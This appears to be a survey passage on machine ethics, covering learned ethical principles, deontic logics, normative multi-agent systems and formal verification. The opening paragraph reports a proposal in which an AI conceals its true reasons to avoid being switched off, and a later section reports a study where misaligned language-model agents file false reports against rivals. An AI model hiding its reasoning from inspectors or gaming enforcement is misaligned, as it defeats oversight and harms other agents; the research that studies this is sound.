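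Lucas and Comstock also start from an assumption that the Andersons deny, that only consequences determine whether an act is right. They concede that any such program must begin with people's intuitions, but they think HedonMed should later be free to abandon them. It would predict how people might react to its decisions and withhold any that seemed so inhumane that people would switch it off. An inspector could then no longer assume that HedonMed's stated reasons were its only reasons for a choice.

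### Exposing conflicts in the law

Hooker and Kim draw on Kant's ethics, while Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, draws on Kant's philosophy of law. Kant thought that because people are moral equals, only a legitimate public authority can settle a dispute about rights, not anyone's private opinion. He also wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable. Wright reads this as a demand that lawmakers and courts make the law consistent, because it is false as a description of the law. For example, one law may require drivers to stop at stop signs while another forbids stopping outside military bases, and the two conflict if a local agency puts up a stop sign outside a base.

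Wright thinks deontic logics should help resolve conflicts between obligations. Suppose one statute requires the punishment of anyone who kills intentionally, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone intentionally. Standard deontic logic does not allow such a conflict. Logics that tolerate conflicts derive both obligations and block certain conclusions from them, which does not help a court decide whether to punish the minor.

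Wright's answer set program treats each rule as open to *qualification*, an exception that stops the rule from applying, and records the qualifications behind each outcome. It finds three answer sets for this case:

- The court punishes the minor and qualifies the rule that protects minors.
- The court does not punish the minor and qualifies the rule about killing.
- The court qualifies both rules and decides nothing.

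A further constraint requires a ruling, which eliminates the outcome without one. Someone with authority must then choose between the other two outcomes and rewrite a rule. In Wright's example of a shooting in self-defence, the program at first has one answer set that forbids the shooting and one that permits it. Criminal law has long accepted self-defence as a justification, so Wright adds that exception to the rule against murder, leaving only the answer set that permits the shooting.

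A court could also resolve the conflict by stating a priority between the two rules. Wright objects to a logic that accepts a conflict without requiring a decision from someone entitled to make one. GenEth partly addresses this objection, because an ethicist has to resolve any contradiction between training cases. But after training, its principle can settle new conflicts that no ethicist has considered, as it did when it left control with a driver who was about to hit someone.

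Wright's proposal is hard to apply when a machine must act quickly. A car outside the military base has to stop or drive on before any court can rule. The program must select one answer set, but Wright does not explain how a machine should do this in an emergency. If the machine used its designers' private judgement, it would do what Kant says nobody has the authority to do.

### Is a learned principle still Ross's theory?

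Ross also wanted someone to judge each conflict, but he meant the person facing it, not a court. The Andersons' programs replace that judgement with a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes *absolute* principles, under which every act of a certain kind is right or wrong overall, from *contributory* ones, which concern only what counts for or against an act. Ross's duties are contributory. MedEthEx's principle is absolute within its small domain, since a health care worker should always challenge a refusal that meets the principle's conditions. Ross denied that anyone could lay down general rules for comparing duties in this way.

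The Andersons also reversed Ross's view of what we can know. Ross was certain of the duties but considered every verdict on a particular conflict only a probable opinion. The Andersons took the verdicts as given and treated the principle as provisional. In 2009 they planned to learn even the duties from cases, assuming at the start that there is at least one. If only one emerged, they wrote, it would be absolute, and Ross would have been wrong to think there were several.

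MedEthEx has some continuity with Ross, who called the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people the data of ethics, and whose view that harming is worse than failing to help fits what the system learned. The Andersons also never claimed to follow him on conflicts between duties, where they thought his theory needed a supplement. But then his arguments for the duties do not support the learned principle, which has to rest on the cases alone.

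### When a reason changes sides

Particularists play down the role of principles in moral reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, they have both drawn on Ross and argued against him. They share his doubts about absolute principles, but the more radical among them, such as Jonathan Dancy, also reject contributory principles, arguing that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

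GenEth's principles do not allow a consideration that favors an action in one case to count against an action in another. Each clause sets only lower bounds, so a higher score on a duty can never count against an action. Suppose a care robot can tell a resident one of two harmless jokes. The resident would enjoy one more, which is a reason to tell it. But if both jokes humiliated another resident equally, the first resident's greater enjoyment of the humiliation might make that joke the worse choice.

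If the only duties are enjoyment and the avoidance of humiliation, the harmless jokes give a positive case of (1, 0) and a negative case of (−1, 0). The cruel jokes give a positive case of (−1, 0), because the better joke is less enjoyable. GenEth reports a contradiction, since (−1, 0) is now both a positive and a negative case. The Andersons resolve this kind of contradiction by adding a feature, here the enjoyment of someone's humiliation, with a duty to minimise it. The positive cases become (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and a principle can cover both.

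A particularist could reply that the new feature merely describes the exception, and that the list of exceptions may never end. The remedy also works only after someone has thought of the troublesome case. Until then, the robot treats all enjoyment as good. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* questions Dancy's version of particularism on logical and empirical grounds. Even if Dancy is right, a short list of duties might work well enough in a domain as narrow as medication reminders, where few reasons are likely to count for an act in one case and against it in another.

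### Whose consensus, and what if there is none?

The Andersons took the correct answers for MedEthEx from a discussion of similar cases by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and believed that others in the field agreed. When Hooker and Kim checked the source, the only justification they found for saying that notifying an overseer violates autonomy was Buchanan and Brock's expert opinion.

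As an alternative, Awad, Anderson and colleagues propose in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* to show the public short descriptions of value conflicts and learn principles from the answers. They still generally recommend expert input, with citizens' preferences as a possible tie-breaker when experts cannot agree.

In an online experiment, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Most favoured the young over the old, but most also favoured people of high status over people of low status. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, considers such preferences largely irrelevant and argues that machines should instead follow public laws to which everyone could consent. Such laws could not grant hereditary privilege, for example. This requirement would exclude some popular prejudices, but the law is unlikely to specify how often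 a robot should remind someone to take a pill.

The Andersons answered the worry that ethicists disagree by pointing to questions that were once contentious and no longer are, such as whether slavery is wrong. They also expected their method to show whether ethicists disagreed about which features mattered, how strongly each was present, or how much weight it deserved, which might help resolve the dispute. Where disagreement remained, they thought machines should not make the decision.

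Hooker and Kim object that "not making a choice is itself a choice". The Andersons' rule makes sense as advice about which jobs to give to machines, but disagreements can also arise in the middle of a permitted job. If a care robot stops because ethicists disagree about whether it should keep its promise of privacy, it leaves a fallen patient on the floor. Its designers could have it call a person in every disputed case. But in EthEl's dilemma, calling a person is one of the two disputed actions, so the designers would have to settle the dispute before using that default.

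## How do norms govern many agents at once?

When a care robot calls a nurse, it involves a second agent, who has other patients and duties. A hospital ward may have several care robots, a delivery robot, scheduling software and a dozen staff, and what one of them ought to do often depends on what the others are doing. Computer scientists call such a group a *multi-agent system*. *NMAS TUTORIAL EASSS08* (Boella, Grossi and van der Torre, 2008) repeats a 2005 definition under which the system is *normative* if it has explicit norms, its agents can decide whether to follow them, and it specifies how far the agents may change them. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) suggests that artificial agents might need norms to collaborate with people, because norms are a key element of human social intelligence.

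With several agents, it matters whose duty something is. In standard deontic logic, "it is obligatory that someone answers the alarm" does not specify who should answer. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) describes this as a limitation of symbolic deontic logic, which has difficulty distinguishing personal obligations, such as "You must submit the report", from impersonal ones, such as "Taxes must be paid". If the ward had only an impersonal norm about alarms, every robot could leave the alarm to another. A designer can avoid this by attaching the norm to a *role*, so that whichever robot is on night duty must answer alarms until its shift ends. Many obligations are also owed *to* someone. The care robot promised the patient privacy, so the patient, but not the delivery robot, can release it from that promise.

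A group also needs ways to detect violations and respond to them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two arrangements in classic multi-agent systems. In one, guardian agents watch the others and can fine or exclude violators. In the other, any agent that detects a violation can impose a sanction itself. The norms may also change while the agents are working. A hospital might let the head nurse set quiet hours on the ward but not change the rules about medicines, and the robots would need a way to determine which changes to accept.

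### Constitutive norms

Norms tend to be more abstract than the facts a machine can observe. A *regulative norm* obliges, forbids or permits something, such as disclosing private information. A *constitutive norm* specifies what counts as such a thing, in the form "X counts as Y in context C". Following the philosopher John Searle, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a signature, which counts as a contract on a document that sets out the terms, but not on a blank sheet of paper. The contract may then create a permission to use something and an obligation to pay for it.

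Another of their examples, about a smart speaker, connects an ordinary fact to a legal duty:

1. *Fact*: The speaker's manufacturer is a registered company in Norway.
2. *Constitutive norm*: Being a registered company in Norway counts as doing business legally there.
3. *Regulative norm*: A company doing business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.

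The manufacturer must therefore comply with the GDPR, which in the example rules out collecting users' data without their explicit permission. Registration as a company thus helps to determine what a microphone in a user's home may record. If Norway introduced a new legal way of doing business, the designer could add one constitutive norm for it, and every existing rule about businesses would apply.

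Liao and colleagues apply constitutive norms only to what is the case, not to what ought to be. For example, if a manufacturer ought to register in Norway but has not, it is not yet doing business there legally. A program that concluded otherwise would be treating an unmet obligation as if it had been met.

People who accept the same regulative norms can still disagree about constitutive ones. For example, a hospital and a patient may agree that the care robot must not disclose private matters, but disagree about whether a fall in the bedroom counts as private. If they agreed that it did not, the robot could report the fall without breaking its promise.

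### Preventing violations or responding to them

*Regimentation* implements a norm by making violations impossible. For example, a cash machine regiments a daily limit by refusing to pay out more. *Enforcement* leaves violations possible but detects them and responds, for example with a fine or a duty to repair the damage. *Shielding*, a technique that Neufeld and colleagues compare with their own, applies regimentation to a learning agent. Before the agent begins to operate, a program uses a logical specification of safe behaviour to compute a component that keeps the agent out of unsafe states.

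Regimentation is better for a ward's medicine cabinet. An overdose may do irreversible harm, and the cabinet can reliably check the prescription, so it should not release more than the prescribed dose. Enforcement is better for a speed limit on delivery robots in the corridors. A robot taking a defibrillator to a patient whose heart has stopped ought to break the limit, and nobody could list every such emergency in advance. If the hospital records violations and reviews them afterwards, it can excuse this one and act on the others.

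Enforcement has drawbacks too. Someone has to detect a violation before it can be punished, and by then it may already have done harm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that researchers in this field treat sanctions as changes to agents' payoffs. A fine therefore has no effect on a robot whose program ignores fines.

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) argue in *The BOID Architecture* that autonomous agents can violate obligations, and that an agent with conflicting norms must be able to drop one in favour of another. They are answering the suggestion that programmers seldom write norms explicitly into software because a program already models ideal behaviour and should no more break a rule than crash. If a designer tried to regiment both of the care robot's norms, to keep silent and to get help, by making them impossible to break, the robot would have no available action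 after a fall, since even doing nothing would break one of them.

### Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

An agent that can break its norms needs a way to decide when to do so. In BOID, the decision depends on the order of four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Intentions are commitments from earlier decisions. Obligations are motives from outside the agent, and desires are its own motives.

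Each component is a set of "if ... then" rules. The program starts with a collection of the agent's observations and adds the conclusion of one rule at a time. A rule can apply only if its condition is already in the collection and its conclusion does not contradict anything there. After each addition, the program returns to the belief rules to work out the consequences. When rules from several components could apply, the program uses a rule from the component that comes first in the order, and that rule's conclusion blocks any later rule that contradicts it.

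An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders that begin with beliefs, since an agent whose desires override its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. They call an agent *social* if its obligations come before its desires, *selfish* if its desires come before its obligations, and *stable* if its intentions come before both.

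In one of their examples, an agent intends to go to a conference and would like to stay in a luxury hotel. It also has an obligation not to stay in one if it goes. Two stable agents resolve this conflict differently:

- *Beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires (BIOD)*: The program adds the intention to go. The obligation now applies, so the program adds "no luxury hotel", which blocks the desire. This agent is social and stays somewhere cheaper.
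- *Beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations (BIDO)*: The program adds the intention to go and then the desire for a luxury hotel, which blocks the obligation. This agent is selfish and violates its obligation.

These labels can mislead when an obligation is conditional. The order BODI also counts as social, because obligations come before desires. But when the program first reaches the obligations, it has not yet added the intention to go, so the rule about hotels does not apply. The program then adds the desire for a luxury hotel, and then the intention to go. The obligation's condition now holds, but the desire already blocks the obligation, so the social agent ends up in the same hotel as the selfish one.

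Broersen and colleagues discuss a related difficulty in which Al is obliged to do a task for Bob and an incompatible one for Chris. If he does not intend to do Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob. This contrary-to-duty obligation does not arise until Al decides against Bob's task, yet it should affect the decision. Bob's task might be trivial, for example, while failing to tell him would make Al look very unreliable. A program that resolved the conflict between the tasks as soon as it arose would leave this obligation out of the decision, so the full version of BOID works out several complete outcomes before it selects one. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, extended the architecture to anticipatory agents that reason explicitly about which future goals to adopt.

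### An advisor for several stakeholders

BOID resolves conflicts within one agent, but the people a machine affects may want it to follow different norms. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) designed a component that combines the norms of several *stakeholders*, and named it after Pinocchio's conscience. They did not want it to decide by majority vote or always put the law above the manufacturer's wishes.

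Their example is a smart home that detects signs of marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply norms, and the program combines these with its observations and background beliefs to construct five arguments:

- *A (parents)*: A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly, so the house should alert the parents. Once it has done so, it should not alert the police.
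- *B (law)*: A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, so the house should alert the police.
- *C (manufacturer)*: The company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them to the police unless the law requires it.
- *D (teenager)*: If the smoking is for a medical purpose, one cannot infer that it is illegal.
- *E (observation)*: The smoking is recreational.

The next step is to find which arguments attack each other. B contradicts the conclusions of A and C, so it attacks both and they attack it. D attacks B by denying that one of its norms applies, and E attacks D by denying its assumption about a medical purpose. A set of arguments can stand together if no member attacks another and every outside argument that attacks a member is attacked by some member in return. The program looks for *preferred extensions*, which are sets that meet these conditions and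 are not part of any larger set that does.

Nothing attacks E, so E is accepted and D is rejected. This leaves two preferred extensions. In the one containing B and E, the house alerts the police. In the one containing A, C and E, the house alerts only the parents. The procedure eliminates the medical excuse but leaves the main dispute unresolved.

The 2018 version tries to settle it by ranking the values behind the norms. In the example, the order is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. Argument B promotes legality and health, while A and C together promote everything except legality. Liao and colleagues offer two ways to compare these sets of values:

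- Under the *democratic* principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Nothing on the parents' side matches legality, so the house calls the police.
- Under the *elitist* principle, one set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some value in the other. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie.

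The choice between two definitions therefore affects whether the house reports a teenager to the police. With this ranking, the democratic principle also places any set that includes legality above any set that does not, which comes close to always putting the law first.

### When the stakeholders remain deadlocked

The 2023 version checks for dilemmas at four levels instead of using a fixed ranking of values or stakeholders, because people may not agree on a ranking. It can stop at the first level that has no dilemma. In Liao and colleagues' example, the smart speaker has now recorded evidence of a grave danger to society. The users' norms require it to protect privacy and also to report such threats. The manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without permission when it detects a threat. The law supplies the GDPR norm and a general duty to obey the law.

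1. *Each stakeholder separately*: The law's norms favour obeying the law, the users' favour protecting privacy, and the manufacturer's favour collecting data without permission. The example treats all three as incompatible.
2. *All the arguments together*: Two outcomes remain. The speaker either collects data without permission and reports the threat, or protects privacy.
3. *All the norms together*: An argument can now use norms from different stakeholders. The duty to comply with the GDPR appears only at this level, because its constitutive norm came from the manufacturer and its regulative norm from the law. This makes the deadlock worse, with three outcomes instead of two.
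4. *Rules of precedence*: Jiminy has its own rules about which stakeholder prevails in which context. Here the law outranks the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and outranks the users because there is a serious threat. Only one outcome remains, in which the speaker obeys the law, complies with the GDPR and reports the threat.

Combining norms can also resolve a dilemma. If the law permitted businesses in Norway not to protect users' privacy, instead of requiring them to comply with the GDPR, this permission would override the users' norm, and the third level would produce a single outcome.

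If the deadlock remains after all four levels, Jiminy could either leave the machine free to choose any action or pass on the obligations from as many outcomes as it can combine without conflict. Liao and colleagues give no general rule for choosing between these options. In the smart home, the first option would leave the decision about the police to whatever program normally runs the house.

Even when the fourth level works, somebody must write the rules of precedence, which the 2023 design takes as given. The stakeholders could disagree about these rules, as they did about the police. But Jiminy can at least explain its advice. If a user asks why the speaker reported a threat, Jiminy can cite the norm that required the report, the fact that triggered it, and the rule of precedence that defeated the argument for privacy, so the user knows which rule to challenge.

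Alcaraz (2026) trains a learning agent on advice of this kind in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, but warns that such reasoning often works poorly in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear. People also often have to write the norms by hand, and finding every reason that suspends a norm or brings it back into force can be even harder.

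### Norms among language-model agents

Language models may reduce the work of encoding norms in logic, because they can take norms in ordinary language. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents them as a promising alternative. Designers can put norms in an agent's prompt, and training has already made many models less likely to produce harmful or uncooperative text. *Contemporary Agent Technology* calls this training "pre-enforcement". It falls short of regimentation, which would make violations impossible.

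According to *In Search of Machine Normativity*, the classic definition of a normative multi-agent system does not suit language-model agents, because it assumes that someone designed the mechanism by which agents process norms. The designer of a BOID agent, for example, knows that its obligations come before its desires. With a language model, as with an animal, researchers may not know what the mechanism is.

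*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests how agents respond to enforcement in three simulated competitive environments, where they marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. The prompts contained norms adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. The first two environments each had 16 to 64 agents, and the third had 4 to 20. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the main results combine eight random seeds per setting.

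Ye and Steinhardt made half of the agents in each population "bad". Some were versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, that they had trained on bad advice and insecure code. Others had prompts that told them to win at all costs, in some cases by misusing the enforcement system. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which agents had violated a norm. Its judgements agreed with those of a more expensive model for 81–89% of agents, depending on the environment.

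Any agent could report another, and in the simplest system a single report removed the target, which then earned no further reward. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the specially trained bad agents filed many false reports against competitors, though their training had not involved reporting, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also strategic, because an agent that takes too many fish harms all the others, whereas in the other two environments an agent gains by removing any competitor.

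The more robust systems they tested also penalize false reports. These systems estimate each agent's reliability over time and lower the estimate by increasing amounts if the agent keeps filing false reports. When both removed bad agents at the same rate, the best system wrongly removed good agents half as often as the simplest one. It was the most robust overall, but no system was best in every environment and against every kind of bad agent.

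## How have planners and robots been made to reason from explicit obligations?

The kind of enforcement that Ye and Steinhardt tested begins only after an agent has broken a norm, but the designers of a rescue robot or a pilotless aircraft may want to know in advance that it will respect its norms. *Formal verification* can give them this assurance by proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Researchers have proved that particular actions are permissible, that programs choose the least bad plan, that sets of norms are consistent and that learned policies meet an obligation. Each proof is about a model of the world, so it can be relied on in practice only if the model is accurate.

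### Proving that an action is permissible

Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed in 2006 that a robot should perform an action only if it can prove the action permissible in a deontic logic that its designers have chosen. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe this approach as purely logical. Bringsjord and his colleagues tested it on an imagined hospital ward with only two robots and two patients. The proofs depend on axioms about what each action would do, so if an axiom is wrong, a robot can prove that a harmful action is permissible.

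Bringsjord and colleagues later developed *cognitive calculi*, logics that also have operators for belief, knowledge and intention. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used such a logic to encode the *doctrine of double effect*, a principle from Catholic theology. Under this doctrine, an action with both good and bad effects is permissible only if the agent intends a good effect and no bad one, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad.

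Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that reasoned from the same doctrine and refused to evacuate its residents from a fire at night. Its model of the world, in simplified form, had four rules:

- The lights are on if the home switches them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the home tells them to evacuate and they can see.
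- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger.

The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lighting uses resources. Switching on the lights and ordering an evacuation therefore had a total value of 9. But with the lights off, nobody could have seen or left, so the program counted the lights as a cause of people's safety. The lights were therefore a bad effect used as the means to a good one, which the doctrine forbids.

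Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue that approval by the people affected is not enough. Each line of the model looks reasonable, and many people would have approved the model without noticing the consequence. The system's developers could not at first agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a separate, later effect of the lights being on, so that the lights would no longer be bad and resource use would not be what enables people to see.

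### Choosing the least bad plan

A robot that acts only when it can prove an action permissible may be unable to act when every option breaks a norm. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) instead proved that their agent, Ethan, chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". Ethan reasons with beliefs, desires and intentions, as BOID does. A separate planner proposes plans for a pilotless aircraft and labels each with the collisions or breaches of aviation rules it might involve. Ethan then ranks the plans by the principles they violate.

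Dennis and Fisher describe an emergency landing with four principles. From most to least serious, they forbid harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The aircraft has up to four plans:

- Land in an empty field, which violates nothing.
- Land on an empty public road, which risks damage to property.
- Land in a field with overhead power lines, which also risks damage to property.
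- Land in a field with people in it, which risks harming them.

The researchers used a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a property holds in all of them. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that theirs examines the agent's actual code rather than a separate description of it. The check runs before deployment, so it does not slow the agent down, according to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026). The four plans allow only 15 combinations. The researchers checked the agent with each one and confirmed, for example, that it would land on the road only if no empty field was available. But the principles give the aircraft no reason to prefer the road to the power lines, since both plans violate the same principle.

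A related test involved a robot that can step in front of a person walking towards danger. The researchers gave it Asimov's three laws as a trial code of ethics, despite the laws' known shortcomings. Under each law, a task could be better than, worse than or as good as another, so comparing three tasks in pairs gives 27 possible combinations. The model checker went through all the combinations and confirmed that the robot violated the third law, self-protection, only when every other task violated the first or second. Mermet's *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* also starts from a rule that orders conflicting moral rules, derives formal properties from it and proves that an agent's behaviour has them.

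These proofs show that a program follows its ranking, but they don't show that the ranking is right. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking scenarios whose correct answer people agree on. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it would always evacuate in a fire, by day or night. Neither kind of check covers the robot's perception. If the planner labels a crowded field as empty, Ethan will land there, and the proof will still be valid. The design also assumes that the aircraft's normal operation is already ethical. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes, Ethan's ethical reasoning is meant for exceptional circumstances, so the aircraft has to recognise when they arise.

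### Planning under norms

Ethan compares complete plans that another program supplies. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, let norms guide the planning itself. They use the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about action and change that represents a *situation* as the sequence of actions that led to it. Programmers can combine actions into larger programs in Golog, a language that lets them leave some choices to the agent.

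In this system, a norm has the form "if the agent is committed to doing X, it ought to do Y". Norms are prima facie and can conflict. The following procedure combines them into a ranking of possible actions, from which the agent's all-things-considered obligations follow:

1. Give rank 0 to every action that satisfies all the norms.
2. Keep only the norms whose conditions the agent cannot meet without breaking some norm on the current list.
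3. Give rank 1 to the remaining actions that satisfy all the norms still on the list, then repeat from step 2 with the next rank.

Suppose a household robot ought not to move an antique vase, but if it does, it ought to move it gently. Leaving the vase alone has rank 0. The second norm applies only if the robot breaks the first, so the procedure keeps only the second on its list. Moving the vase gently satisfies this norm and has rank 1, while moving it roughly has rank 2. The example has the same structure as Forrester's gentle murder case, and the procedure handles it without contradiction.

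The robot compares longer plans by adding up the ranks and preferring the plan with the lowest total. Later acts cannot lower the total, so a bad act continues to count against a plan. Claßen and Delgrande prove that, under certain restrictions, they can compile the ranking into one extra number in the agent's theory of action. An ordinary planner can then minimise this number without deontic reasoning.

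The ranking is sometimes too coarse. In Chisholm's case, telling the neighbours he is coming and then going to help has rank 0, and telling them and not going has rank 2. Every sequence in which Jones does not tell them has rank 1, whether or not he then goes. If he cannot reach them by phone, going and staying at home therefore rank equally. Hansson's logic can rank an unannounced visit above staying at home.

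Norms with exceptions also cause trouble. Claßen and Delgrande encode a norm against eating with one's hands and an exception requiring that pizza be eaten that way. Eating pizza by hand gets rank 1, which is worse than the rank 0 for eating nothing, so under this encoding the agent ought to avoid pizza. They attribute this result to their method of combining norms, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal rather than what is right.

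The evidence consists of worked examples with two or three norms each, rather than experiments. The norms cover single actions or pairs of consecutive actions. The system leaves out loops and ignores the conditions that make an action possible. Its guarantee assumes that the agent's theory correctly describes the effects of the agent's actions.

Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, also use the situation calculus to show how actions create and end obligations. In their example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires an obligation to get it locked again. Locking the door ends this obligation but creates an obligation to notify the manager, which ends when the agent does so. An obligation persists until some action ends it, so a programmer does not have to list the actions that leave it unchanged.

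Kalala and colleagues also extend *regression*, a method that works backwards through a sequence of actions, to obligations. A program can use it to turn a question about what the agent ought to do now into one about the initial situation. This would suit legal contracts, in which a delivery might create a duty to pay. But the theory has been applied only on paper, to an example with one door. The example sets no deadline for locking the door, so an agent could keep postponing it without violating its obligation. Kalala and colleagues leave violations and contrary-to-duty obligations to future work.

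### Checking the norms themselves

A proof that an action follows from a set of norms has little value if the norms contradict each other, because in many logics any conclusion follows from a contradiction. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that lets designers check norms for contradictions. They can also change the deontic logic, since nobody has settled which one is best.

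LogiKEy translates each deontic logic into *higher-order logic*, which can make general statements about properties as well as about individual things. Existing provers for higher-order logic can then reason in all the translated logics. For example, Hansson's conditional obligation O(p|q) becomes:

∀w ((q(w) ∧ ∀v (q(v) → R(w, v))) → p(w))

R(w, v) means that world w is at least as good as world v, so the part before the last arrow picks out the best q-worlds. One such logic, Lennart Åqvist's *system E*, takes about 30 lines to translate. Benzmüller and colleagues also cover standard deontic logic and the logic of Carmo and Jones, and they report first experiments with two versions of input/output logic.

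Their example of an inconsistency comes from data protection. Let l stand for "the company processes the data lawfully" and e for "the company erases the data":

1. Ol. The GDPR requires lawful processing.
2. ¬l → Oe. If the company has processed data unlawfully, the GDPR requires it to erase them.
3. O(l → ¬e). Under an agreement with the customer, the company must keep data that it processes lawfully.
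4. ¬l. The company has processed some of Peter's data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, sentences 1 and 3 imply that the company ought to keep Peter's data, while 2 and 4 imply that it ought to erase the data. This is an instance of Chisholm's paradox. A prover derived the contradiction within a few milliseconds. The provers also proved that someone ought to kill Mary, the other person in the example, when the researchers entered that as a query.

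Benzmüller and colleagues then wrote the three norms as conditional obligations in system E. A *model finder* searches for a possible state of affairs in which every given sentence is true. It found one for the norms, so they are consistent. It also found one in which the norms hold and nobody ought to kill Mary.

System E removes the contradiction but, like Hansson's logic, does not permit factual detachment. A program that queried what the company ought to do with protected data, without specifying that the processing was unlawful, would therefore derive that the company ought to keep the data.

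The data protection test involved two people and two items of data. A larger test formalised the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. The provers helped to find and repair some minor faults in the argument. The test showed that the conclusion follows from the premises in an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic. A critic can still reject a premise or the logic, and Kjos-Hanssen's results give some reason to reject the logic.

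The tools cannot settle every question in higher-order logic, because no procedure can, and the model finders search only finite models. When a student encoded a logic of action over time that requires infinite models, the search produced no answers. A prover also cannot check whether the formulas capture what the regulation means.

### Checking a learned policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply deontic logic to reinforcement learning. They represent the world as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome and the rewards. Their logic builds on Horty's work on agency, in which an agent "sees to it" that something is true if its action guarantees it. In their logic, an agent ought to see to something if every policy that maximises its expected reward guarantees it.

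This definition derives an agent's obligations from its rewards, so the designers have to check that the rewards produce the obligations they want. The program that does this works in three steps:

1. Calculate the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. Delete from the model every action that this policy would not choose.
3. Use a model checker to test whether what remains satisfies the required formula.

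In the main example, a drone flying in high wind carries biohazardous material, a heart for transplant, across a small grid to a hospital. It moves in the direction it chooses 70% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction. It receives 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else. The shortest route passes over a children's playground. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, but the policy with the highest reward almost never avoids it.

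Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then adjust the policy without changing the rewards. They calculate how small changes in its choices would affect both the expected reward and the probability of avoiding the playground. When that probability is below 0.75, they change the policy to raise it, and otherwise to raise the reward. The expected reward falls from 142 to almost 120, and the probability settles around 0.75. Giving equal weight to both aims at every step makes the drone avoid the playground almost always, but reduces the expected reward to just under 110. The designers can see how much reward they give up for each level of safety, which would be harder if they had included the playground in the reward as a penalty.

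The method handles exceptions less well. In another version, the drone may fly over the playground if it visits a checkpoint where inspectors check that its cargo is safe. This should allow a shorter route, but the best policy that visits the checkpoint earns less than 40. The policy depends only on the drone's current location, so it cannot take into account whether the drone has passed the inspection.

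Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation. They gave the checkpoint a high reward, so that the drone ought to choose a move with at least a 70% chance of reaching it. If the drone slips north towards the playground, it ought to choose a move with at least a 60% chance of returning to the start, where it can try again. They forced the drone north and confirmed that it had this second obligation.

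However, the drone has not strictly violated its duty, since it chose the right move and the wind blew it off course. It is now obliged to do whatever maximises its reward from its new position. It would have a duty to report the detour or apologise for it only if the designers had rewarded those actions.

The drone's grid has only 16 locations where the drone still has a choice to make, but the checking program can handle much larger problems. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas ran it on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million possible transitions. In the examples they report, checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. They tested policy adjustment only on smaller problems. The largest test used 24 random 12-by-12 grids in which the agent had to discover the rewards itself. On average, the agent's probability of compliance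 rose but levelled out below the required threshold.

Both programs need the probability of every outcome. For the cart, the researchers estimated these probabilities from recorded runs of a random policy and simplified the continuous motion into separate states. The proof therefore covers this simplified model, and a real cart might behave differently. Likewise, if the wind blew the drone off course more often than the model assumes, the guarantee could fail and the adjusted policy could take the drone over the playground more than a quarter of the time.

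## How does a normative supervisor filter a trained agent's actions?

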